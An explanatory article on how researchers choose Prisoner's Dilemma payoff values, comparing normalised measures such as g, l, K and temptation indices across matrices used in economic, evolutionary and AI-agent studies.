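# Choosing payoff values for the Prisoner's Dilemma, and why results depend on the temptation payoff

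## The game and its four payoffs

The Prisoner's Dilemma is a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both earn less when both defect than when both cooperate. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed puzzles like this in 1950 at RAND, an American research institute. The mathematician Albert Tucker named the game and gave it a story, in which a prosecutor holds two suspects in separate cells and offers each of them freedom for informing on a partner who stays silent. Economists, psychologists, biologists and computer scientists have since used the game to study whether and how cooperation survives among players with a reason to cheat.

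The definition of the Prisoner's Dilemma specifies only how the outcomes rank, so researchers who run the game have to choose the payoff numbers themselves. Two studies can therefore differ a good deal in how much a player stands to gain by defecting. It is not obvious whether that difference should matter.

### Why defection wins in a single round

The political scientist Robert Axelrod made the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 points famous in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), and *The role of administrative costs in policies to improve cooperation* (2026) still calls them canonical. The table gives the payoff to the player who chooses the row. The partner's payoffs follow the same table with the roles swapped.

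| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | R = 3 (reward) | S = 0 (sucker's payoff) |
| **Defect** | T = 5 (temptation) | P = 1 (punishment) |

If the partner cooperates, cooperating earns 3 points and defecting earns 5. If the partner defects, cooperating earns 0 and defecting earns 1. Defecting earns more in both cases, so a player who wants points should defect whatever the partner does. Game theorists therefore call defection a dominant strategy. The same reasoning applies to the partner, and two players who both follow it earn 1 point each, when they could have earned 3 each by cooperating.

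This argument depends on the order of the payoffs, not their particular values. T > R means that a player does better by defecting against a cooperator, P > S means that a player does better by defecting against a defector, and R > P means that both players do worse under mutual defection than under mutual cooperation. Together these give the payoff ordering, T > R > P > S, and any four numbers in that order produce a Prisoner's Dilemma. Changing the 5 to 500, for example, leaves each comparison the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* points out that, for the argument to work, each player needs to know only their own payoffs. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, the one outcome from which neither player can gain by switching alone.

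In a common limiting case, P equals S, so a player facing a defector gets the same payoff from defecting as from cooperating. This game is called a weak Prisoner's Dilemma.

### The efficiency condition

Most researchers who study repeated play also require that 2R > T + S, which the ordering of the payoffs does not guarantee. This efficiency condition ensures that two players do better by always cooperating than by taking turns defecting while the other cooperates. With Axelrod's values, players who take turns alternate between 5 and 0, an average of 2.5 a round, compared with 3 from mutual cooperation. If T rises to 7 and the other values stay the same, the payoffs are still in the right order, but taking turns now averages 3.5. A researcher who counted cooperative moves would score such a pair at 50 per cent, although both players do better than they would by cooperating every time.

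Taking turns requires at least two rounds, so the condition matters most in repeated play, but it also matters in a single round. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that when T + S exceeds 2R, two players can both beat mutual cooperation, on average, by randomising privately. With T = 7, if each cooperates with probability 5/6 and defects otherwise, each can expect about 3.08 points, slightly more than the 3 from mutual cooperation. The gain is small, but it means full cooperation is no longer the ideal against which to measure other outcomes.

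The condition also limits how far T can be raised on its own. With R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, T must lie between 3 and 6. Raising it above 6 strengthens the incentive to defect, but it also means that the players earn more in total when one defects and the other cooperates than when both cooperate.

### Playing more than once

If the game is played only once, the dominance argument implies that players who care only about their own payoff should defect. Repeated play may make cooperation worthwhile, because a player can respond to a defection in a later round.

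In theory, repeating the game does not lead to cooperation if both players know exactly when it will stop. In the last round, neither has future cooperation to protect, so both defect. Knowing this, they have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. In practice, people in long games of fixed length behave much as they do in games with no announced end, until the last few rounds.

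The standard remedy is to leave the end uncertain. After each round the game continues with some probability, which most economists write as δ and call the discount factor. δ can also represent impatience, as the weight a player puts on the next round's payoff compared with this round's, and the arithmetic is the same. A stream of one point per round is worth 1 + δ + δ² + …, or 1/(1 − δ). At δ = 0.9 that comes to 10 points, so with Axelrod's values endless mutual cooperation is worth 30 points and endless mutual defection 10. As δ falls towards zero, the game gets closer to a single round. The uncertain future does influence people in the laboratory. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016) surveyed experiments in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* and found cooperation more likely where the theory allows it as an equilibrium.

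A strategy for the repeated game is a rule for what to do after any history of play. Four strategies recur throughout the literature, each defined by its opening move and its response to the previous round. Akin (2013), in *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, calls such strategies memory-one. In the table, C stands for cooperate and D for defect, and the row labels give the payoff that the player using the strategy has just received.

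| | Always defect | Grim trigger | Tit-for-tat | Win-stay, lose-shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First round | D | C | C | C |
| After R | D | C | C | C |
| After S | D | D | D | D |
| After T | D | D | C | D |
| After P | D | D | D | C |

Grim trigger, which Axelrod describes as "permanent retaliation", means cooperating until somebody defects and then defecting for good. Tit-for-tat means cooperating first and then copying the partner's last move. It won both of Axelrod's computer tournaments, in which programs sent in by game theorists and hobbyists played one another.

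A player using win-stay, lose-shift repeats a move that has just earned T or R and switches after P or S. In *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat* (1993), Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund credited the rule with two advantages, both visible in the table. First, it recovers from mistakes. Suppose two players using the rule are cooperating and one defects by accident. That player earns T and defects again, while the partner earns S and switches to defection. Both then earn P and switch back to cooperation. After the same mistake, two tit-for-tat players would go on trading defections until another mistake broke the pattern. Second, a win-stay, lose-shift player who has defected once against an unconditional cooperator keeps defecting and earning T. The rule does badly against someone who always defects, because it cooperates every second round and earns S.

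None of these strategies is best against every opponent. With δ = 0.9, always defecting against a tit-for-tat player earns 5 in the first round and a discounted total of 9 from later rounds. That makes 14, compared with 30 for cooperating throughout. But against a partner who always defects, no strategy earns more than always defecting.

The strategy table contains no payoff values. Even win-stay, lose-shift requires only that T and R count as successes and P and S as failures. Doubling T would leave the table unchanged, but it would change the strategies' payoffs against one another and so, perhaps, which one a player would choose. How far T can rise before the gain from defecting outweighs the later losses depends on δ.

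### The temptation payoff and the temptation gain

The incentive to defect on a cooperator is the temptation gain, T − R, though people often talk as if it were T itself. The defector receives T but gives up R, for a gain of 2 points in Axelrod's matrix. Adding one point to both T and R raises the temptation payoff but leaves the gain at 2. Lowering R from 3 to 2 raises the gain to 3 without changing T. It also reduces the benefit of mutual cooperation over mutual defection, R − P, from 2 points to 1, so either change could explain a subsequent drop in cooperation. Gächter, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner’s Dilemma*, find this kind of confounding in much of the earlier experimental work.

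How much the temptation gain should count depends on how likely the partner is to cooperate. Call that probability p, as the player judges it. Then

- cooperating earns, on average, pR + (1 − p)S;
- defecting earns, on average, pT + (1 − p)P.

Subtracting the payoff for cooperating from the payoff for defecting gives the expected gain from defecting:

**p(T − R) + (1 − p)(P − S)**

P − S is the exploitation loss, the amount a player loses by cooperating with someone who defects. T appears only in the term p(T − R), so raising T by one point raises the expected gain from defecting by p points. If a player is certain to meet a defector, p is zero and T does not affect the choice.

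With Axelrod's values, the gain from defecting is 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, which is 1 point for a player who expects defection and 2 for a player who expects cooperation. At T = 4, the temptation gain and the exploitation loss are both 1, so defecting gains one point whatever the player believes. At T = 5.5, just inside the efficiency condition, the gain is 1 + 1.5p. Raising the temptation payoff therefore increases the incentive to defect most for players who most expect cooperation, which is odd for a value that researchers often treat as a simple way to make cooperation harder.

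### Why the numbers should matter at all

As long as the ordering holds, T − R and P − S are both positive, so the expected gain from defecting is positive for every p. A selfish player in a one-shot game therefore defects whether T is 3.01 or 500. Gächter and colleagues also conclude that if people cared only about material payoffs, the relative size of those payoffs would make no difference.

If the numbers do change behaviour, they must do so in some other way. A player who expects further rounds has to weigh the gain from defecting against the cooperation they may lose later. A player with other motives, such as concern for the partner, has to weigh those against the gain, so the size of the gain matters. In a population whose members copy whoever did better, the differences in earnings can influence which behaviour spreads. An agent that learns by trial and error may adjust more sharply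 after a reward of 50 than after a reward of 5, even if each is the highest payoff in its game. A person or language model shown the payoffs in a table may react to how the numbers look. These effects need not depend most on the same payoff, or even push behaviour in the same direction.

When players care about their partner's payoff, raising T can push two equally altruistic players in opposite directions if they hold different beliefs about what the partner will do. Hashidate (2026), in *Social Preferences and Cooperation*, supposes that each player values their own payoff plus some fraction α of the partner's, and works out how large α has to be before cooperating is worthwhile. With R = 3, P = 1, S = 0 and T = 4, the threshold is one third, whatever the player expects of the partner. If T rises to 5, the threshold rises to two thirds for a player sure that the partner will cooperate,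 but falls to one quarter for a player sure that the partner will defect. This is because cooperating with a defector gives the defector T, so a higher T makes cooperating more generous. Probably few people reason their way to generosity towards someone they expect to cheat them, but the model is an ordinary one.

So far the payoffs have been money or points, which experimenters can control. Much of game theory uses the same letters for utility, a measure of how much a player wants each outcome, all things considered, and the two meanings are easy to confuse. Akin gives the example of a prisoner who goes free after informing on a partner but then has to worry about the partner's friends. The prison terms are the same, but the prisoner wants that outcome much less, perhaps less than mutual silence, in which case the game in utilities is no longer a Prisoner's Dilemma. Altruism can have the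 same effect. If both players in Axelrod's matrix have an α of one half, the values of T, R, P and S become 5, 4.5, 1.5 and 2.5. S is now higher than P, so the best response to a defector is to cooperate. When payoffs are utilities, dominance is nearly a matter of definition, and someone who cooperates in a one-shot game with full understanding has shown that their utilities have a different order. One-shot cooperation does need explaining when the payoffs are money. An experimenter who raises T by a dollar knows how much the money has changed, but can't tell from the payoff table how much a player's utility has changed, or whether it has changed by the same amount for every player.

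## Measuring the incentive to defect

If Axelrod's payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 are in dollars, then payoffs of 500, 300, 100 and 0 cents give the same game. Adding 10 to each of Axelrod's payoffs gives 15, 13, 11 and 10, which is harder to compare with the original. A player still gains 2 points by defecting against a cooperator, but on top of 13 points instead of 3. Whether that makes defection less tempting depends on how one measures the incentive, and researchers have devised many measures that often give conflicting results.

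### Changes of unit

In game theory, if the payoffs are utilities, turning dollars into cents or adding 10 points to every payoff makes no difference. Both changes are positive affine transformations, which replace each payoff x with ax + b, where a is positive and both a and b are the same for every payoff. Turning dollars into cents means a = 100 and b = 0, and adding 10 points means a = 1 and b = 10.

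A player chooses between options by comparing their expected utilities. If one option is worth 3 on average and another 2, the transformation turns these into 3a + b and 2a + b. The first is still higher, because a is positive and b adds the same amount to both. The player therefore ranks all options, including gambles, as before, so the best replies to each strategy stay the same, and so do the Nash equilibria. The two players can have different values of a and b, since neither needs to compare their own utility with the other's. The argument also holds when the game is repeated. In an infinitely repeated game with discount factor δ, adding b to every payoff adds b/(1 − δ) to a player's total, regardless of how anyone plays.

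Ratios of differences between payoffs stay the same when the unit or zero point changes, but ratios of the payoffs themselves generally change with the zero point. For example, adding 10 to each of Axelrod's payoffs cuts T/R from 1.67 to 1.15 but leaves (T − R)/(R − P) at 1. The same is true of temperature scales. A room at 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as one at 10, because in Fahrenheit the figures are 68 and 50. However, a rise from 10 to 30 degrees Celsius is twice as large as a rise from 10 to 20 on either scale.

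Tewolde (2021) proved in *Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best Response Sets* that, among transformations that work player by player and strategy by strategy, only positive affine ones preserve the equilibria of every game. Other transformations can still preserve the equilibria of a particular game. In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, any transformation that keeps the four payoffs in order leaves mutual defection as the only equilibrium. Squaring Axelrod's payoffs, for instance, gives 25, 9, 1 and 0, which is still a Prisoner's Dilemma. But T + S is now 25 and 2R is only 18, which breaks the efficiency condition, so squaring changes the repeated game in a way that a change of unit could not.

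An affine transformation of the utilities does not change the strategic structure of the game, but people or learning programs may still react to the size of the numbers. If their behaviour changes after such a transformation, the cause must be something other than the strategic structure.

### Four payoffs become two numbers

Since the unit and the zero point are arbitrary, a researcher can choose convenient ones. Economists often subtract P from every payoff and then divide by R − P, the cooperation gain, a normalisation that Gächter and colleagues also apply to their own games. Mutual cooperation is then worth 1 and mutual defection 0, whatever they were worth before. Axelrod's payoffs become 4, 2, 0 and −1 after the subtraction, and 2, 1, 0 and −0.5 after the division. In general the normalised matrix is

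| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 1 | −l |
| **Defect** | 1 + g | 0 |

where

- **g = (T − R)/(R − P)**, the temptation gain divided by the cooperation gain;
- **l = (P − S)/(R − P)**, the exploitation loss divided by the cooperation gain.

Axelrod's matrix has g = 1 and l = 0.5. Defecting against a cooperator raises a player's payoff by as much as moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation would, and cooperating against a defector lowers it by half that amount. The expected gain from defecting is now pg + (1 − p)l for a player who thinks the partner will cooperate with probability p.

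The efficiency condition also gets shorter. With the normalised payoffs, 2R > T + S reads 2 > 1 + g − l, or

**1 > g − l**

In Axelrod's matrix, g − l is 0.5. If l stays at 0.5, g has to stay below 1.5, which is equivalent to T < 6 in the original points.

Every Prisoner's Dilemma is thus a point on a plane with axes g and l, and matrices that differ only in their units or zero point have the same coordinates. For example, 500-300-100-0, 15-13-11-10 and Axelrod's matrix are all at (1, 0.5). A weak Prisoner's Dilemma, in which P equals S, lies on the edge where l is zero. On the diagonal, where g = l, a player gains the same amount by defecting whatever the partner does.

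The incentive to defect is measured relative to R − P because players who meet again can lose that amount in each later round if they defect now. In the matrices 4-3-2-1 and 7-6-1-0, T − R and P − S are both 1 point, so the incentive to defect in a single round is identical. If each round has a 0.2 chance of leading to another, a player can expect 0.25 further rounds on average. Against a partner who plays grim trigger, defecting now and in every later round gains 1 point at once and loses R − P in each round after that. The expected net gain from defecting is therefore 0.75 points in the first game, where R − P is 1, and −0.25 points in the second, where R − P is 5. Dividing by R − P captures this difference: g and l are both 1 in the first game and both 0.2 in the second.

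### The same quantities in evolutionary game theory

Biologists and physicists who model the spread of cooperation derived g and l differently and gave them other names. Ito and Tanimoto (2018) recount in *Scaling the phase-planes of social dilemma strengths shows game-class changes* that modellers first described a game by the raw differences T − R and P − S. They used T − R for the strength of the "gamble-intending dilemma", the pull towards exploiting a partner, and P − S for the strength of the "risk-averting dilemma", the pull towards avoiding exploitation. These two differences are enough to describe a game in an infinitely large population where members meet at random and more successful behaviours spread.

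Tanimoto showed in 2009 that the raw differences might be insufficient once modellers add a mechanism that favours cooperation, such as repeated meetings, reputation or kinship. Wang, Kokubo and colleagues proposed a new pair of parameters, identical to g and l, in the 2015 paper *Universal scaling for the dilemma strength in evolutionary games*. Ito and Tanimoto write these parameters as (T − R)/(R − P) and (P − S)/(R − P).

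The equations for repeated meetings illustrate why the scaled pair is enough. If two players meet again with probability w, and cooperators stop cooperating with anyone who has defected, the totals over the whole encounter form a new two-by-two game. Working through Ito and Tanimoto's payoffs for this case gives

- new g = g − w(1 + g);
- new l = (1 − w)l.

These formulas depend on no other feature of the payoffs. At w = 0.2, a game with g = l = 1 becomes one with g = 0.6 and l = 0.8, which is still a Prisoner's Dilemma. A game with g = l = 0.2 becomes one with g = −0.04 and l = 0.16. The negative g means that defecting against a cooperator now gives a lower payoff than cooperating, which agrees with the sums for 7-6-1-0 above.

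If g is negative and l is positive, the game is a stag hunt, in which each player does best by matching the partner. If g is positive and l is negative, the game is Chicken, also called the snowdrift game, in which each player does best by doing the opposite of the partner. If both are negative, cooperation is the dominant strategy and there is no dilemma. *Relationships between dilemma strength and fixation properties in coevolutionary games* (2019) plots all four kinds of game on a plane whose axes are the two scaled strengths.

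The evidence partly supports Wang and colleagues' claim that their scaling is universal. They proved that in an infinite, randomly mixing population, under any of five mechanisms, the two numbers alone determine which strategies can resist invasion and in what proportions strategies can coexist. They found a similar result for the probability that one strategy takes over a finite population. Mobilia (2015) explains in *Re-parametrizing the dilemmas* that this second result matters because chance plays a large part in small populations, and the older rescaling could not be used to determine which strategies are stable there. For populations on networks, the evidence comes from simulations, and Wang and colleagues exclude highly heterogeneous ones from their claim. Mobilia adds that whether the scaling helps when selection is strong, or when the two players have different payoffs, remains an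 open question.

Recent studies use the scaled strengths, but often in a form that does not isolate the effect of the temptation payoff. *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions* (Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) fixes T − R and P − S at 1 and treats a larger R − P as a weaker dilemma, so g and l both equal 1/(R − P) and fall together. *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Weng and Lee, 2026) uses the normalised matrix for its learning agents, with R = 1 and P = 0, but keeps g equal to l. Making the game harsher therefore raises T and lowers S by the same amount. If cooperation then falls, the larger temptation gain and the larger exploitation loss are equally plausible causes.

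### Shares of the payoff range

Psychologists took a different yardstick, the full distance from the worst payoff to the best. Mark the four payoffs on a line, from S at the bottom to T at the top. Two marks in between, P and R, divide the line into three gaps: P − S, R − P and T − R. With Axelrod's values the line is 5 points long and the gaps are 1, 2 and 2. Dividing each gap by the whole length gives three indices:

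- **K = (R − P)/(T − S)**, which is 2/5, or 0.4;
- **greed index = (T − R)/(T − S)**, also 0.4;
- **fear index = (P − S)/(T − S)**, which is 1/5, or 0.2.

They sum to 1, because the three gaps together make up the line. (Some researchers use the words greed and fear for the raw differences T − R and P − S, which have no such constraint.)

The psychologist Anatol Rapoport introduced K in 1967 as a single number for how far a payoff matrix favours cooperation. It lies between 0 and 1, and a higher value means that mutual cooperation offers more relative to the other payoffs. Several meta-analyses use K to compare experiments that used different payoffs. Greed and fear instead separate two reasons a person might have for defecting, the wish to exploit a cooperator and the wish not to be exploited.

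In terms of g and l, K is 1/(1 + g + l), so it depends only on the sum of the two incentives. Two matrices can therefore have the same K but different greed and fear indices. For example, (T, R, P, S) = (5, 3, 1, 0) and (4, 3, 1, −1) both have R − P = 2 and T − S = 5, so K is 0.4 for each. The first has a greed index of 0.4 and a fear index of 0.2, and these values are swapped in the second.

A player's beliefs determine which of the two games gives the stronger reason to defect. Defecting gains an average of 1 + p points in the first game and 2 − p in the second, where p is again the probability that the partner cooperates. The incentive is therefore stronger in the first game when p is above 0.5 and in the second when p is below 0.5. At p = 0.5, both gains are 1.5. K in effect measures the incentive to defect for a player who thinks the partner is equally likely to cooperate or defect.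 That is a reasonable summary if nothing is known about the players' expectations, but matching two games on K does not match the incentives of players who are optimistic or pessimistic about their partners. Gächter and colleagues similarly object that games with very different incentives can have the same K, and they cite experiments in which such games produced different rates of cooperation.

Because the three shares sum to 1, raising the greed index means lowering K, the fear index or both. In a 2001 experiment, Schmidt and colleagues held T and S constant and varied R and P. Lowering R in that design raises the greed index and lowers K by the same amount, which is the confounding that Gächter and colleagues object to. The shares do simplify the efficiency condition, since 2R > T + S holds exactly when the greed index is below one half.

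Another index from the psychological literature concerns risk. A cooperator receives either R or S, and a defector either T or P. In 2012 Au and colleagues compared the spread of the first pair with that of the second:

**riskiness = (R − S)/((R − S) + (T − P))**

For Axelrod's matrix this is 3/(3 + 4), or 0.43. Cooperating is the riskier choice when the value is above one half, and defecting is when it is below. Au and colleagues wanted to know whether a person's attitude to risk affects their choice, so the spread of outcomes was a natural thing to measure. The index also relates to the player's beliefs about the partner. It equals one half exactly when g = l and exceeds one half when l is larger. In the latter case, a player who becomes more confident that the partner will cooperate has less to gain by defecting. Of the two matrices with K = 0.4, the first has a riskiness of 0.43 and the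 second 0.57.

The name "riskiness index" can mislead, however, because raising T lowers the index without changing the outcomes of cooperating. The index falls because a higher T widens the spread of a defector's payoffs. Gächter and colleagues also note that a researcher who finds more cooperation in riskier games may only be seeing the effect of a smaller temptation gain.

Stivers, Murphy and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Prisoner's Dilemma Indexes*, collected the indices they could find and sorted them into six families, which they relate to prosociality, greed, fear and risk. No index they tested explained more than 7.57 per cent of the variance in cooperation. Some of the indices are equivalent, and some overlap is unavoidable because g and l determine the whole matrix apart from its unit and zero point. Any index that does not depend on the unit or zero point can therefore be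 calculated from g and l. Riskiness, for example, equals (K + fear index)/(1 + K), so an experimenter who fixes K and the fear index also fixes riskiness.

### Percentages of a payoff

The economist Friederike Mengel wanted to compare the effects of temptation and risk across many existing experiments. Mengel (2015), in *Risk and Temptation*, described temptation as the percentage gain from defecting on a cooperator, and risk as the percentage loss from cooperating with a defector. The published version, Mengel (2018), applied the two measures to 96 studies with more than 3,500 participants. Gächter and colleagues give the formulas, along with a companion index for the efficiency of cooperation:

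- **TEMPT = (T − R)/T**;
- **RISK = (P − S)/P**;
- **EFF = (R − P)/R**.

For Axelrod's matrix these come to 0.40, 1 and 0.67. TEMPT is the share of the temptation payoff that a player would forgo by cooperating, here 2 points out of 5. The ordinary percentage gain from 3 points to 5 is 67 per cent, because it divides those 2 points by 3 instead.

Percentages are useful for comparing experiments run in dollars, pounds and points, because multiplying every payoff by the same number doesn't affect them, but adding a constant changes them. Adding 10 points to each of Axelrod's payoffs lowers TEMPT from 0.40 to 0.13, RISK from 1 to 0.09 and EFF from 0.67 to 0.15, while g, l and K stay the same. Laboratories might create this difference by accident if one pays a $10 show-up fee separately and another builds the $10 into the payoff table. Gächter and colleagues therefore suggest that normalised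 indices may be better for comparing studies with different show-up fees.

The percentages may reflect how people experience temptation, since 2 extra points may be less tempting on top of 13 than on top of 3. If so, the index should fall when the payoffs rise. But this interpretation requires knowing what people treat as zero. Someone who regards the first 10 points as already theirs may see payoffs of 15, 13, 11 and 10 as 5, 3, 1 and 0, and we can't tell from the payoff table whether they do.

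The zero point also causes more mundane problems. If S is 0, as in Axelrod's matrix, RISK is (P − 0)/P, which is 1 for every positive P, whether the exploitation loss is 0.1 points or 2.9. If P is 0, as in a normalised matrix, RISK can't be calculated because it involves dividing by zero. Subtracting 2 from Axelrod's payoffs gives 3, 1, −1 and −2. RISK is then −1 and EFF is 2, and neither figure makes sense as a percentage loss or gain.

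In a post for the LSE Business Review, Mengel illustrates temptation and risk with her favourite example, the television show *Golden Balls*, in which two finalists each choose to split or steal a jackpot. If both split, they share it equally. If only one steals, the stealer takes everything, and if both steal, neither gets anything. With a jackpot of 100, the payoffs are T = 100, R = 50 and P = S = 0. Mengel calls the temptation substantial and the risk small, since a player facing a stealer gets nothing either way. Her reading is sensible and consistent with l = 0, but the RISK formula gives 0/0, which is undefined. The show is a weak Prisoner's Dilemma with g = 1, and it just misses the efficiency condition because taking turns at stealing would pay exactly as well as splitting.

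Choosing between percentages and normalised measures affects what an experiment appears to hold constant. Gächter and colleagues built eight games so that TEMPT, RISK and EFF would vary independently. Two of them were (600, 500, 200, 90) and (600, 500, 400, 180). TEMPT is 0.17 and RISK is 0.55 in both, so only EFF differs, falling from 0.60 to 0.20. But the normalised measures of both incentives to defect increase, g from 0.33 to 1 and l from 0.37 to 2.2. If people cooperate less in the second game, researchers could attribute the drop to lower efficiency or to greater temptation and risk, depending on which measures they use. Gächter and colleagues deal with this by analysing g and l separately among games with the same EFF.

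### Raising the temptation payoff alone

The table gives each measure for Axelrod's matrix and three others. In the second column of numbers, only T changes, from 5 to 5.5. The third column is for the matrix with the same K as Axelrod's, and the last adds 10 to every payoff.

| Measure | 5, 3, 1, 0 | 5.5, 3, 1, 0 | 4, 3, 1, −1 | 15, 13, 11, 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| g | 1 | 1.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| l | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
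| K | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Greed index | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Fear index | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Riskiness | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| TEMPT | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| RISK | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.09 |
| EFF | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.15 |

When only T rises, g, TEMPT and the greed index increase, while K and riskiness decrease. The measures without T in their formulas, l, RISK and EFF, stay the same. The fear index falls even though a player who cooperates with a defector loses as much as before, because that loss is now a smaller share of a wider payoff range. In a statistical analysis based on greed and fear, a rise in T would therefore appear as both an increase in greed and a decrease in fear, although players have no reason to be less afraid.

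The two measures, g and TEMPT, also change by different amounts as T rises. With Axelrod's other payoffs, each extra point of T adds 0.5 to g. TEMPT rises from 0.25 to 0.40 when T goes from 4 to 5, and from 0.40 to 0.50 when T goes from 5 to 6. If cooperation fell by the same amount at each step, its graph would be a straight line against g and a curve against TEMPT.

The measure g is useful for isolating the temptation payoff because T appears in g but not in l. Changing another payoff can change both measures. Lowering R from 3 to 2.5 in Axelrod's matrix raises g from 1 to 1.67 and l from 0.5 to 0.67. Although P − S is still 1 point, l rises because its denominator, R − P, has shrunk.

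Changing the payoffs can therefore produce the same game whether or not T is raised. In the 5-3-1-0 matrix, raising P from 1 to 2 and leaving the other payoffs unchanged gives g = 2 and l = 2. Raising T from 5 to 7 and lowering S from 0 to −3, with R and P unchanged, also gives g = 2 and l = 2. The two resulting matrices differ only in unit and zero point, so they are the same game for players who care only about utility.

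## Payoff matrices in use, and why none became standard

Researchers have used Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs in half-cents, points and years in prison. Some of their matrices differ only in their units, while others share little more than the payoff ordering. When Jung and Hoey (2017) chose payoffs for a simulation in *Socio-Affective Agents as Models of Human Behaviour in the Networked Prisoner's Dilemma*, they found "little agreement on reward values" beyond that ordering, despite the very large number of earlier studies.

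### From half-cents to 5-3-1-0

Flood and Dresher wanted to test whether people would learn to play a Nash equilibrium. In January 1950 they had two colleagues, the economist Armen Alchian and the mathematician John Williams, play a Prisoner's Dilemma 100 times for pennies. In the order T, R, P, S, Alchian's payoffs were 1, 0.5, 0 and −1 cents, and Williams's were 2, 1, 0.5 and −1. That makes g = 1 and l = 2 for Alchian, and g = 2 and l = 3 for Williams, so Williams had more reason to defect by both measures. Yet Williams cooperated 78 times and Alchian 68, and *Prisoner’s Dilemma (Psychology)*, an encyclopedia article, reports that both defected in only 14 rounds.

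Most later studies gave both players the same payoffs, as Tucker did when he presented the game to Stanford psychologists that year. In Tucker's handout, a prisoner who is the only one to confess gets a reward of 1 unit, and a prisoner who stays silent while the other confesses pays a fine of 2. If both confess, each pays 1, and if neither confesses, both go free. Adding 2 to each payoff gives 3-2-1-0, where g and l are both 1.

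Anatol Rapoport and Albert Chammah studied the effect of the payoffs themselves, and their book *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1965) covers experiments with seven matrices. In three of these, R was 1 and P was −1, while T was 2, 10 or 50 and S was −2, −10 or −50. T rose as S fell, so g and l both rose from 0.5 to 4.5 to 24.5. Comparing the three shows the effect of increasing both incentives to defect, but not how much of that effect is due to the temptation payoff.

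Axelrod's tournaments, by contrast, used a single matrix, 5-3-1-0. *The Evolution of Cooperation* requires the payoffs to satisfy the ordering and the efficiency condition, and explains that only their relative sizes matter, but it gives no particular reason for these four numbers. Their origin is unclear, but psychologists had been using small whole numbers for two decades, so Axelrod may have taken the matrix from an earlier experiment. It is at least convenient, since with S = 0, P = 1 and R = 3, the only whole numbers for T that satisfy both conditions are 4 and 5, and 5 gives the larger temptation gain.

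The tournaments made the matrix famous, and software has helped keep it in use. The Axelrod library, a widely used Python package for running such tournaments, uses 5-3-1-0 by default, according to its documentation page *Play Contexts and Generic Prisoner's Dilemma*. Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, use the same payoffs to study how a language model reasons during repeated play. They explain why the ordering of the payoffs creates a dilemma but not why they chose these values.

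Axelrod's matrix also appears with a constant subtracted from every payoff. In one set of teaching examples, a buyer and a dealer earn 4, 2, 0 or −1, which are Axelrod's payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 minus 1. The prisoners in the next example face 0, 2, 4 or 5 years, which are Axelrod's payoffs minus 5 if each year in prison counts as −1.

### The matrices side by side

Other researchers have chosen different values. Jung and Hoey, who simulated emotionally guided agents on a network, used three matrices. They chose 3-2-1-0 because these are the smallest non-negative whole numbers in the right order. They took 1.4-1-0-0 from a study of agents that imitate their neighbours, where a temptation payoff of 1.4 had produced widely varying behaviour. The third, 11-10-1-0, came from an earlier paper on the same kind of emotional agent.

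*Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor, 2018) fixes R at 3 and P at 1, leaving only the temptation gain and the exploitation loss to choose. Setting both to 1 gives the paper's payoffs of 4-3-1-0. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025) starts from 10-6-2-0 and multiplies these payoffs by 0.1 and by 10 to test whether language models respond to the size of the stakes. *Tuning Cooperative Behavior in Games with Nonlinear Opinion Dynamics* (Park, Bizyaeva and colleagues, 2021) sets T = 40, P = 5 and S = 0, and compares R = 15 with R = 30.

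*Preference-based opponent shaping in differentiable games* (Qiao, Hu and colleagues, 2024) uses the negative matrix 0, −1, −2, −3, in which learning agents lose 1 each when both cooperate and 2 each when both defect. Qiao and colleagues call this matrix "traditional", although other researchers call 5-3-1-0 canonical.

The table compares these matrices and three families of games that modellers often use. It also includes 40-35-5-0 to show how a small change in R affects Park and colleagues' game.

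| Matrix | T | R | P | S | g | l | K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axelrod's tournaments | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| Huynh and colleagues | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| Smallest whole numbers | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Negative version | 0 | −1 | −2 | −3 | 1 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Baumann and colleagues | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Park and colleagues, R = 15 | 40 | 15 | 5 | 0 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
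| Park and colleagues, R = 30 | 40 | 30 | 5 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.63 |
| Variant with R = 35 | 40 | 35 | 5 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.75 |
| Donation game | b | b − c | 0 | −c | c/(b − c) | c/(b − c) | (b − c)/(b + c) |
| Weak Prisoner's Dilemma | b | 1 | 0 | 0 | b − 1 | 0 | 1/b |
| Family with S = 1 − T | T | 1 | 0 | 1 − T | T − 1 | T − 1 | 1/(2T − 1) |

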